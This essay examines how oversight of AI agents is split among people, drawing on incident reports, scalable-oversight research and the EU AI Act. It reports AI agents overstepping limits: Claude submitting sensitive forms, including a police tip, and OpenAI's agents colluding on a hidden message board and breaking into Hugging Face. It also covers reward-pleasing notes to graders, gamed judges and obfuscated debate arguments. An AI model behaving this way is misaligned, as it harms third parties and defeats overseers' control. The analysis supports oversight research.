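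Anthropic's staff had the authority to stop the test, and presumably had records of what the model did. The police had the context to know what a tip about an open murder case can lead to, but they couldn't know that an AI model had written this one. Because the pages were chosen at random, probably nobody at Anthropic had thought about the police site before the model reached it. The three colleagues have a liaison who knows the database, even if the liaison says nothing, but this test apparently had nobody in that role for most of the pages the model might visit.

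*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes the case along with others in which Claude submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and said it had notified each government agency involved. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

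Cutting off access is like having the director always pause the agent. It prevents the harm without anyone having to know which websites are sensitive, but Anthropic loses whatever it could have learned by testing its models on the real web.

### Eight weeks from the first sighting

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July concerned the most serious of these incidents. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an improvised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a technical report in August, together with a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The technical report from OpenAI gives this account of what people noticed and did:

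| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Neither document describes any step to stop the agents |
| 27 June | After an automated alert, responders traced suspicious activity to the test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the test |
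| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | Another alert led investigators to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | They began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

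About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the shutdown. The discovery that OpenAI's own agents were behind the break-in came 23 days after the advice not to stop the test. After the alert on 19 July, it took about a day to find the connection and start shutting the tests down.

It is unclear who could have stopped the test in June. The on-call staff "advised", which may mean that someone else had the final say, or that the staff could have stopped the test themselves but saw no need to. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who decides, so the staff may not have been sure either.

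Several groups each had part of the technical insight. The team in May and the responders in June had seen agents passing messages to one another. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or its significance. They had the authority to keep the tests closed, but they appear to have treated the episode as an ordinary security fault that their staff had repaired. OpenAI also writes that recognising this kind of behaviour can take specialists in both security and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend).

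This is close to the three-person example. The leaders knew that agents had taken over a service, and others knew that agents were cooperating. Together, these facts suggested that repairing the service might not be enough, because the agents could find a new way to cooperate once the tests resumed, as they did on 8 July.

The responders on 27 June did connect the suspicious activity, the test and the message board, but the on-call staff still advised against stopping. So some people probably had most of the relevant facts and judged them less serious than they were. More messages between teams might not have changed that judgment, though a specialist in alignment might have.

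Comparing information did work on 20 July, when one exchange between OpenAI and Hugging Face connected evidence that the two companies had held separately for days. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

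### Who has to be sure

OpenAI's monitors now alert staff to dangerous behaviour by models, and the people who receive the most severe alerts may end the experiment. The main change is that OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

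By Moses's theorem, someone who may act only when a condition holds must know that it holds. In June, the staff seem to have required a justification for stopping the test, so they would have had to know that the activity was dangerous before stopping it. The new rule requires a justification for continuing instead, so the responders must know that the alert is false to continue the test.

This would make things much easier for the three colleagues, because nobody would have to combine the two facts. Letting the agent run is safe if either p or q is false, so the director could continue after one report from the engineer or the liaison that their fact is false. If p and q both hold, neither the engineer nor the liaison can truthfully give that report, and the director pauses the agent after 30 minutes. The automatic stop covers cases where the director never sees the alert. But something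 must still raise the alarm, and the agent can do damage during the 30 minutes.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but an alert did reach the responders on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and the test continued. Better monitors would have helped only if people had responded differently, which the 30-minute rule is meant to ensure. The rule will be hardest to follow when alerts are frequent, most are false and each pause delays an important project, and it hasn't yet been tried under those conditions.

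### The companies' own accounts

Almost everything known about what people did in these cases comes from the companies. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident without payment. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts and could talk to staff, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour and excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. So their work doesn't confirm what the on-call staff knew in June or what the leaders knew on 5 July.

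A company's first account can also change. The post of 21 July, as summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity. The August report added that an internal team had seen signs of it in May. The two documents OpenAI published in August also differ slightly. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting a fault.

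Anthropic revised its account more openly. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. Six weeks later it withdrew this assessment, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said about its own beliefs. Anthropic misjudged the models at first even though it had complete transcripts of what they wrote, and an employee's thoughts during a busy shift in June are likely to be less well documented.

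Anthropic also says it follows a "blameless" approach to such reviews, which focuses on fixing problems instead of finding culprits. This probably makes people more willing to talk. The review of Elaine Bromiley's death wasn't meant to assign blame either, but it still described what the anaesthetists, the surgeon and the nurses each did. The laboratories mostly write "we", so a reader who sees "we decided to launch" can't tell whether the testers objected, whether they were in the room or whether the person who decided had heard them first-hand.

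### Warnings that look clear afterwards

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early sightings with hindsight. The team that saw them in May may have been dealing with many other oddities that came to nothing. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts the on-call staff received in June or how many were harmless, so we can't judge whether the advice of 27 June was careless. The same problem arises with the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off.

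Security specialists took a harsher view. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed warnings despite evidence of suspicious behaviour, and that its monitoring and governance had significant gaps. This is a fair assessment of the eight weeks overall, and OpenAI largely agrees with it. It is less useful for judging any single decision, because the people who made that decision had only the information available that day.

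Reviews also leave out most of the occasions when a team did its job. If a tester's unease had stopped the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would have had little reason to publish anything. These cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often teams with divided knowledge and authority succeed. Reviews also leave out incidents that nobody has found, and without the request from METR, the January incident might still be undiscovered.

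Anthropic does describe catching one problem early. In February 2026, while training a model called Mythos Preview, staff noticed it was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to please whatever graded its work. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version. In April it also stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty.

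The February case is a success worth studying. Somebody noticed an oddity whose importance wasn't obvious, and word of it reached people who were willing to discard three days of expensive work. But Anthropic covers the case in a single paragraph and doesn't say who noticed the notes, whom they told or whether anyone disagreed.

Laboratories could fill this gap by recording every request to stop a test or a launch, including those that managers refused and those that proved unnecessary. Outside investigators could then compare the warnings that people acted on with those they ignored. METR's agreement with Anthropic makes this partly possible. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information, so investigators can ask them what they knew and whom they told.

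## Can AI work be checked in pieces that nobody sees whole?

Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts because no group of people could have read them. Other AI work, such as a diagnosis that draws on several fields of medicine, is short enough to read but too specialised for any one person to judge. Some alignment researchers have therefore tried to divide the judging among many people, or AI models that imitate people, so that each checks a piece small enough to understand. If this works, an overseer could trust a conclusion even if nobody has followed the whole argument for it.

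### A tree of small questions

The idea is called factored cognition. The non-profit research organisation Ought (2018) describes it as breaking the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces that people can work on without knowing the big picture.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described an idealised version in 2016. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine himself. In effect, Hugh can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Suppose he has to prove a conjecture and sees that he could do it with three simpler results. He asks the machine for each one. The copy who gets a question either answers it or divides it again, and each answer goes back to whoever asked, until Hugh has all three results and can finish the proof.

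If the tree has ten levels and everyone in it asks ten questions, it needs about 1.1 billion people, which is too many to assemble. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes explained how training could approximate such a tree. Developers train a model to imitate a person who does small tasks. The person then passes parts of a larger task to that model, and the developers train a second model to imitate the two working together. Each time they repeat this, the new model imitates a deeper tree.

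The three colleagues could use a very small tree. The director would ask the engineer whether the agent is writing to the database and the liaison whether the database is live. Neither would need to know why, so neither would have to realise that p or q matters. But the director would still have to think of both questions.

### What Ought tried

From September to November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteers solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. In *solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans estimate that a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four, in about 48 hours of total work. The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of one wrong line of code, which no player found in their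 ten minutes.

One player remembered spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. That player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Most players had little practice, and there was no comparison group of people working alone, so the experiment is better evidence of what goes wrong in a relay than of how well one could work.

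Ought also tried trees. In its first experiments, groups took at least one to two hours to answer reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, that one person could answer in five to ten minutes. Ought (2018) concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

In March 2019 Ought switched from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of answers, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge must decide what a critic thought of an album but can read at most 650 characters. Two experts have read the whole review, and one is honest while the other tries to make the judge accept a wrong answer. The judge may ask up to six questions, and for each one another judge decides in the same way which expert to believe. Ought had not yet shown that this worked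 reliably. One tree of questions was still unfinished after more than two months, with 22 people working on 195 assignments.

The last experiment, which Ought published in January 2020, used about 50 claims about film reviews, roughly half of them true. An expert who had read the review supported each claim with subclaims and quotations, and another expert chose quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed.

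| What the judges evaluated | Share of true claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| The claim, its subclaims and quotations | 42% | 91% | 69% |

Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the results. With another reasonable choice, accuracy in the last row fell to 59%, not much better than guessing. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, which is a serious problem when every step has to pass. If judges accept a sound step with probability 0.9, a sound argument of four steps passes with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and one of twenty steps with 0.12.

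Some false claims passed because judges missed a gap between the evidence and the conclusion. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history, not its political statement. The expert who argued against the claim could only quote from the review, and no quotation made the gap clear.

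Evans (2020) announced the results in a forum post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The researcher Wei Dai commented that they didn't seem very conclusive and that no further updates seemed to have followed. Current AI models could work through such trees much faster than Ought's volunteers, so time is less of an obstacle now, but greater speed doesn't resolve a more basic objection.

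### Flaws that nobody can find

Checking every step of a large argument takes a lot of work. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, is meant to make this unnecessary. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person judges between them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a step that relies on a software library, and the dispute comes down to which version of the library is in use. A person can check that in a minute without reading the program.

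Debate works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater says that it has none, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but finding out which one would mean factoring the number, and common forms of encryption depend on how hard that is. If the honest debater guesses a range, the dishonest one divides it into ten smaller ranges, and almost every claim that gets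 checked will be true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, since the honest argument looks so different from the dishonest one. But in their physics debates, they saw no reliable difference between the two kinds of argument. An honest argument, like a dishonest one, can be long and depend on every step. In both cases the judge hears one debater say a flaw is unlikely and the other say there must be one somewhere, and every step the judge looks at seems fine.

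Spot checks don't help much when a single mistake can ruin an argument. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, the same 50 checks would find a mistake in a failed argument more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that debate can be trusted for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

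The problem also shows a limit of the logicians' model of knowledge, which leaves out the work of drawing conclusions. A number has the same factors in every possible situation, so in the model anyone who knows the number also knows its factors, and the debaters trivially have distributed knowledge of where the mistake is. Yet two honest debaters could talk for years without finding the factors, while the engineer and the liaison need only two messages to combine p and q.

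Experts may also have difficulty because they often know things they can't justify in steps a layperson could check. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. The testers who felt GPT-4o was slightly off would probably have done badly in a debate that required them to say exactly what was wrong.

### Making the arguer find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change who has to locate the error. In their prover-estimator debate, one AI model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover must then choose a subclaim and judge whether its probability is too high or too low. The two models repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer. The prover earns a reward for correctly identifying whether the estimator's probability was too high or too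 low, and larger errors earn more.

Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the mistake among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

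The main theorem has two parts. An honest estimator can stop a dishonest prover from profiting on average, using computing effort comparable to the prover's, even if the argument is obfuscated. An honest prover can win against any estimator, but only under two assumptions:

- Provability: some available AI model can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up.
- Stability: small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ.

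For example, suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. For "p and q", ρ is 2, because either fact could be wrong. If a conclusion depends on 100 facts that must all be true, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each fact could add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion fails.

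The prover can split those 100 facts in half repeatedly, which lowers ρ to 2 at each level but takes seven levels. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, so here it is only 1/256. The smaller this reward is, the more computing the estimator needs to keep a dishonest prover from earning as much. Using fewer levels with more subclaims at each doesn't solve this well, because the bound on the estimator's computing includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

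If either assumption fails, the method may reject a sound argument, but it still doesn't reward a false one. For oversight, this seems the better way to fail, provided that rejecting good work does little harm. But it also makes the method least helpful with long, delicate arguments, where people most need help. An early version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers found and corrected, and they are now among the paper's authors. *Avoiding Obfuscation* claims only that the protocol mitigates the problem, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical work on stability.

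The theorem applies when both models play almost as well as they can, but training may not produce such models. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator games. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful. Better training might prevent these failures, but so far the guarantee is only theoretical.

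Ordinary debate has a better record. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single AI adviser, but only when the judge was capable enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models trained by debating before a fixed, weaker AI judge gamed their rewards less than models given standard training on AI feedback. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference described in its title and still counts the exploitation of judges as an open problem. An organisation that replaces human judges with cheaper AI judges may therefore lose much of the benefit.

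### Specialists who can only say no

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness isn't a heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show that such answers from specialists are enough to estimate how often an AI model is right, even if no specialist understands a whole case.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, each with its own specialist. For every question, the organisers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the correct answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer. Because the specialist is picked at random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

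Let A be the model's accuracy, and let R be the share of the "no" cases in which the specialist ruled out the answer that the model had given. If the specialists make no mistakes:

- When the model is right, which happens with probability A, nobody rules out its answer.
- When the model is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong ones, so the specialist rules it out with probability 1/(K − 1).

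Therefore

R = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and so A = 1 − (K − 1)R.

With four options (K = 4) and a rate R of 10%, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%. Yin and colleagues write the formula as A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q = 1 − R is the share of cases in which the model avoided the ruled-out answer. The two formulas are equivalent, and theirs also gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Ruling out an answer gives less information than identifying the correct one, so the method needs more ruled-out answers. Matching the precision of n correct answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out ones, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 386 ruled-out answers for every 100 correct ones. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 7,100.

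The organisers must choose the specialist at random for the estimate to be accurate. Suppose a model is 70% accurate and, when it is wrong, tends to give the most tempting wrong answer. To save time, the organisers ask the specialist for that answer only half as often as they should. The specialists then rule out the model's wrong answers one time in six instead of one in three, so R drops to 5% and the model appears to be 85% accurate. Specialists' mistakes can lower the estimate. If they fail to recognise one in ten cases from their own field, the estimate for the same model falls to about 64%.

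No specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the "yes" and "no" replies from tests with known answers, so the results show that the statistics work but not whether doctors or analysts would give reliable replies. On a medical exam, 300 ruled-out answers gave an average estimate of 92.7% over three runs, the same as the model's accuracy on the full test. On a broader exam, the average estimate was 77% and the actual accuracy was 78%, but the three estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points. Combining ruled-out answers with some correct ones reduced this to less than 2 points.

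The method worked poorly when there were many options. In one task, a model had to assign Japanese financial reports to 16 industries. With the smaller set of reports, the model's estimated accuracy was about 11% based on ruled-out answers alone, compared with 19% based on the correct answers in the sample.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automated search for better ways of combining AI agents. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three tests. For each system, the researchers tried two ways of scoring and reported the better result, which probably makes the systems look a little better than they are.

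So a group can find out how often a model is right even when no member could answer the questions. This helps someone deciding whether to use the model at all. It helps the next patient less, because with four options, asking one randomly chosen specialist per question exposes only half of the wrong answers. The specialist exposes a wrong answer either by covering the model's answer and saying no, or by covering the correct answer and saying yes. Asking every specialist would settle the case, since three reliable noes leave one possible answer, just as the engineer's and the liaison's facts together rule out every situation but one.

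All this requires a complete list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the engineers responsible for different parts of a product could each confirm that a fault isn't in their part. But if the fault comes from two parts that work badly together, every engineer may truthfully say that their own part works.

### From a verdict to an intervention

These methods address epistemic access. An overseer could use them to learn that a model's answer is wrong, or that its argument can't be trusted, even if nobody understands the whole answer or argument. They do less to ensure that somebody can act on what the overseer learns and wants to.

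During training this matters less, because the judge's verdict becomes a reward that changes the model automatically. A system in use needs someone who has the authority to stop it, hears the verdict in time and accepts it. A tree that takes two months, like Ought's, would be too slow to stop an agent that is corrupting a database. Even a quick verdict can go unheeded, as the findings of OpenAI's responders did in June 2026.

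Debate doesn't require everyone who contributes to want to reduce risk, because its rules assume that a debater may lie, and they give its opponent a reason to expose the lie. In the method of Yin and colleagues, the specialists don't need to see the model's answer, which makes it hard for them to favour the model. But somebody still has to choose the questions, judge honestly and act on the result. In the three-person example that would largely be the director, who would have to pause an important project after seeing only the last step of the argument for doing so.

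## Must one person still meet every condition?

Even when a team can check an AI system's work in pieces, somebody has to act on the result, perhaps without understanding most of the pieces. Some philosophers object that at least one person should both understand the system and recognise that they will have to answer for what it does. Lawmakers face a similar choice between requiring a fully qualified overseer and letting an organisation divide the job.

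### One human who understands

The demand for such a person comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built one from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia may stop someone from responding to a good reason to go outside, and a victim of brainwashing acts on reasons that aren't really their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these requirements into two conditions for a system under meaningful human control:

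- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons that people have, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

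A system can give the right answers and still fail to track what matters. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking doesn't require a single person, since the reasons a system tracks may come from operators, designers or legislators. Baum and colleagues want the reasons to belong to a particular role, because a reason everyone has, such as making the world better, doesn't identify whose reasons the system is following.

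Tracing does require a single person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its use, as a case about weapons shows. The programmers know the limits of a weapon but don't feel responsible for its use, because they expect the commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders know they are responsible but overestimate the weapon, because they have too little training. No individual meets both requirements "at the same time". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap and that the weapon may be outside meaningful human control.

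They want people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards. The programmers could see a reason not to use the weapon but leave that decision to the commanders, who would hold back if they saw the reason themselves. This is a good argument against leaving the two groups as they are. But it doesn't show that one person must understand everything, because the programmers could correct the commanders' mistake by telling them when not to use the weapon.

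Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently assess everything that Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists for a general to consider before using an autonomous weapon. His list includes the weapon's accuracy, the presence of civilians, the risk that an enemy will take over the software, the operators' training and whether the general's staff could switch the weapon off at once. A general would presumably answer several of these questions by asking the staff.

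In the three-person example, the engineer understands the AI agent but not what it could do to the department's records. The director knows who will have to answer for the agent but understands neither the agent nor the database. Nobody satisfies the tracing condition, unless someone who could find out by asking counts as "in the position to understand". Reading the phrase that way could make the condition very weak, since almost any director could find out in principle. It seems reasonable to count only people who know whom to ask and have a reason to ask before the damage is done.

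Later accounts differ in how strictly they require one person. *Meaningful human control* (2021) still requires at least one human with a proper moral and technical understanding, but refers to the "relevant person or persons" who must be in a position to have it. This could mean several people who each understand the system, or several who understand it between them. Baum and colleagues, writing about AI agents in 2026, still describe tracing in terms of at least one human. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (July 2026), move furthest from the single overseer, treating oversight as a responsibility shared by the companies building AI agents and the organisations using them.

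### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include tools for sifting job applications. Suppose the three colleagues' agent is one of these tools. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk under the European Commission's guidelines, so the organisation can't escape the Act's duties by having people approve the results.

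The oversight duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them in July 2026, and the requirements for providers and deployers now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. But they let the Commission limit how Article 14 applies to some products for which other EU law already provides equal or better protection.

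European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Its fourth paragraph lists five things that a high-risk system must enable "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" to do. Sterz and colleagues matched the list to their own conditions. The last column below shows who could do each thing in the three-person example:

| What overseers must be able to do | Oversight conditions | Who could do it |
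|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Epistemic access | Engineer |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control | All three |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Engineer and liaison together |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Causal power and self-control | Director |
| Intervene or stop the system | Causal power and self-control | Director |

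The wording of Article 14(4) doesn't settle whether each overseer must be able to do all five things it lists. If a school must ensure that the adults on a trip can drive the minibus and give first aid, most people would accept one adult who can drive and another who can give first aid. Article 14(4) also refers to overseers in the plural, and it applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues infer from this phrase that not every system needs every measure in full.

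Article 26(2) is harder to read this way. It requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A similarly worded rule, that a school must choose adults with a clean criminal record, clearly applies to each adult. But what is "necessary" can depend on a person's part in the work, just as the minibus driver needs a licence and the first-aider doesn't. On this reading, the engineer needs the competence to read logs and the authority to raise the alarm, but not the authority to pause the agent.

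This seems the better reading, though courts may disagree. It still limits how an organisation can divide the abilities, because Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Sterz and colleagues treat this as a minimum that the oversight measures must reach. An organisation that assigns each of the five abilities to someone would probably still fall short if the engineer's reports never reached the director. But Article 14 has no rule about what overseers must tell one another, and Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, though they note that its large penalties give people a reason to comply.

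The amended Article 4, on training in AI, also supports this reading. It requires organisations to help their staff understand AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment doesn't weaken Article 26(2)'s demand for competent overseers, but it suggests that the legislators expected people in different jobs to know different things.

### Guidance on dividing the job

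In its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, recommends dividing oversight among several people. For a smart insulin pump, one of its examples, the organisation should bring together people who can cover the medical treatment, the technical operation and the risks to patients. Doctors receive information about doses in medical terms, and technicians receive the same information in technical terms. A doctor must approve or adjust each dose before the patient takes it.

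In the guide's hypothetical case, a fault in the device gives wrong blood values, the pump proposes the wrong dose and no doctor checks it. But a doctor who checks the dose against the same wrong values may well approve it. A technician might notice the faulty sensor without knowing how dangerous the dose is for this patient. So the team needs a rule requiring the technician to report sensor faults to the doctor before the next dose.

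AESIA also wants a "Human in Command" who has ultimate responsibility and makes the critical decisions. It doesn't require this person to have all of the team's medical and technical knowledge.

A European standard could eventually settle more of the details. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the German standards body, has clauses on reviewing who has which oversight task, on overload and conflict, and on cases where it is technically impossible for people to intervene in real time. DIN published the draft in August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October, so its content may change. If the EU formally adopts the standard, courts will presume that organisations that follow it comply with the Act, but they will still make the final decision on whether oversight is effective.

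### Two people who must both confirm

The Act explicitly requires more than one person for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" rules out a pair in which one person understands faces and the other has the authority. Each person must be able to judge the match, so the second is a backup and the two don't meet the conditions jointly.

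Suppose each person has a 0.1 probability of confirming a false match and a 0.1 probability of rejecting a true one. If they judge independently, the probability that both confirm a false match is 0.1² = 0.01, but the probability that at least one rejects a true match is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Requiring both to confirm therefore reduces wrongful action but increases wrongful inaction. That makes sense when a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest, but it would be a bad rule for pausing a dangerous AI agent, because it would make a needed pause less likely.

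The benefit also depends on the two people's independence. If both compare the same blurred photographs, they may make the same mistakes, as the two-person crews who relied on one display may have done. The Act's recital on oversight, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from different organisations, but it also allows one of them to be the system's operator. The draft European standard has a clause on keeping the reviewers independent. The two-person rule also has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat it as disproportionate. A false match can have some of its most serious consequences in these areas.

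### Adding up what employees know

American courts have had to decide whether a company can know something that none of its employees knows. In United States v. Bank of New England, a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above that amount but hadn't reported these. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction in 1987, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and that a company's knowledge is the sum of them.

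The organisation in the three-person example knows "p and q" under this legal doctrine of collective knowledge, even if the engineer and the liaison never speak. The doctrine closely resembles distributed knowledge and has the same weakness. The bank supposedly knew that it should file the reports but didn't file them. The doctrine stops a company from benefiting when it scatters information among its staff, but it gives the company no grounds to claim that its overseers had epistemic access.

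Later courts were reluctant to add up employees' states of mind to prove fraud. In Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions (2004), an appeals court looked for a guilty state of mind in the officials responsible for a misleading statement, not in the company's staff as a whole. In United States v. Science Applications International Corporation (2010), another appeals court refused to let the government combine innocent facts that different employees knew to prove that a contractor knowingly made false claims.

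This reluctance seems right. If one employee knows that a statement is false, and another makes it sincerely believing it is true, the two together have not lied. For much the same reason, a team's intentions are not simply the sum of its members' intentions.

The 2010 decision left open another way to hold a company liable. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, it may have acted in deliberate ignorance or with reckless disregard for the truth. Similarly, the jury in the Bank of New England case could convict if it found the bank flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duty. Under both rules, a court can ask why no one combined the information, without pretending that someone did.

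### What a single overseer can do better

A fully qualified person doesn't have to wait for messages. Suppose the AI agent damages 100 records a minute and each message waits five minutes before anyone reads it. Someone who sees p and q together can pause the agent at once. If the engineer and the liaison both write to the director immediately, the agent damages 500 records before the director reads the messages. If the engineer has to ask the liaison, who then writes to the director, it damages 1,000.

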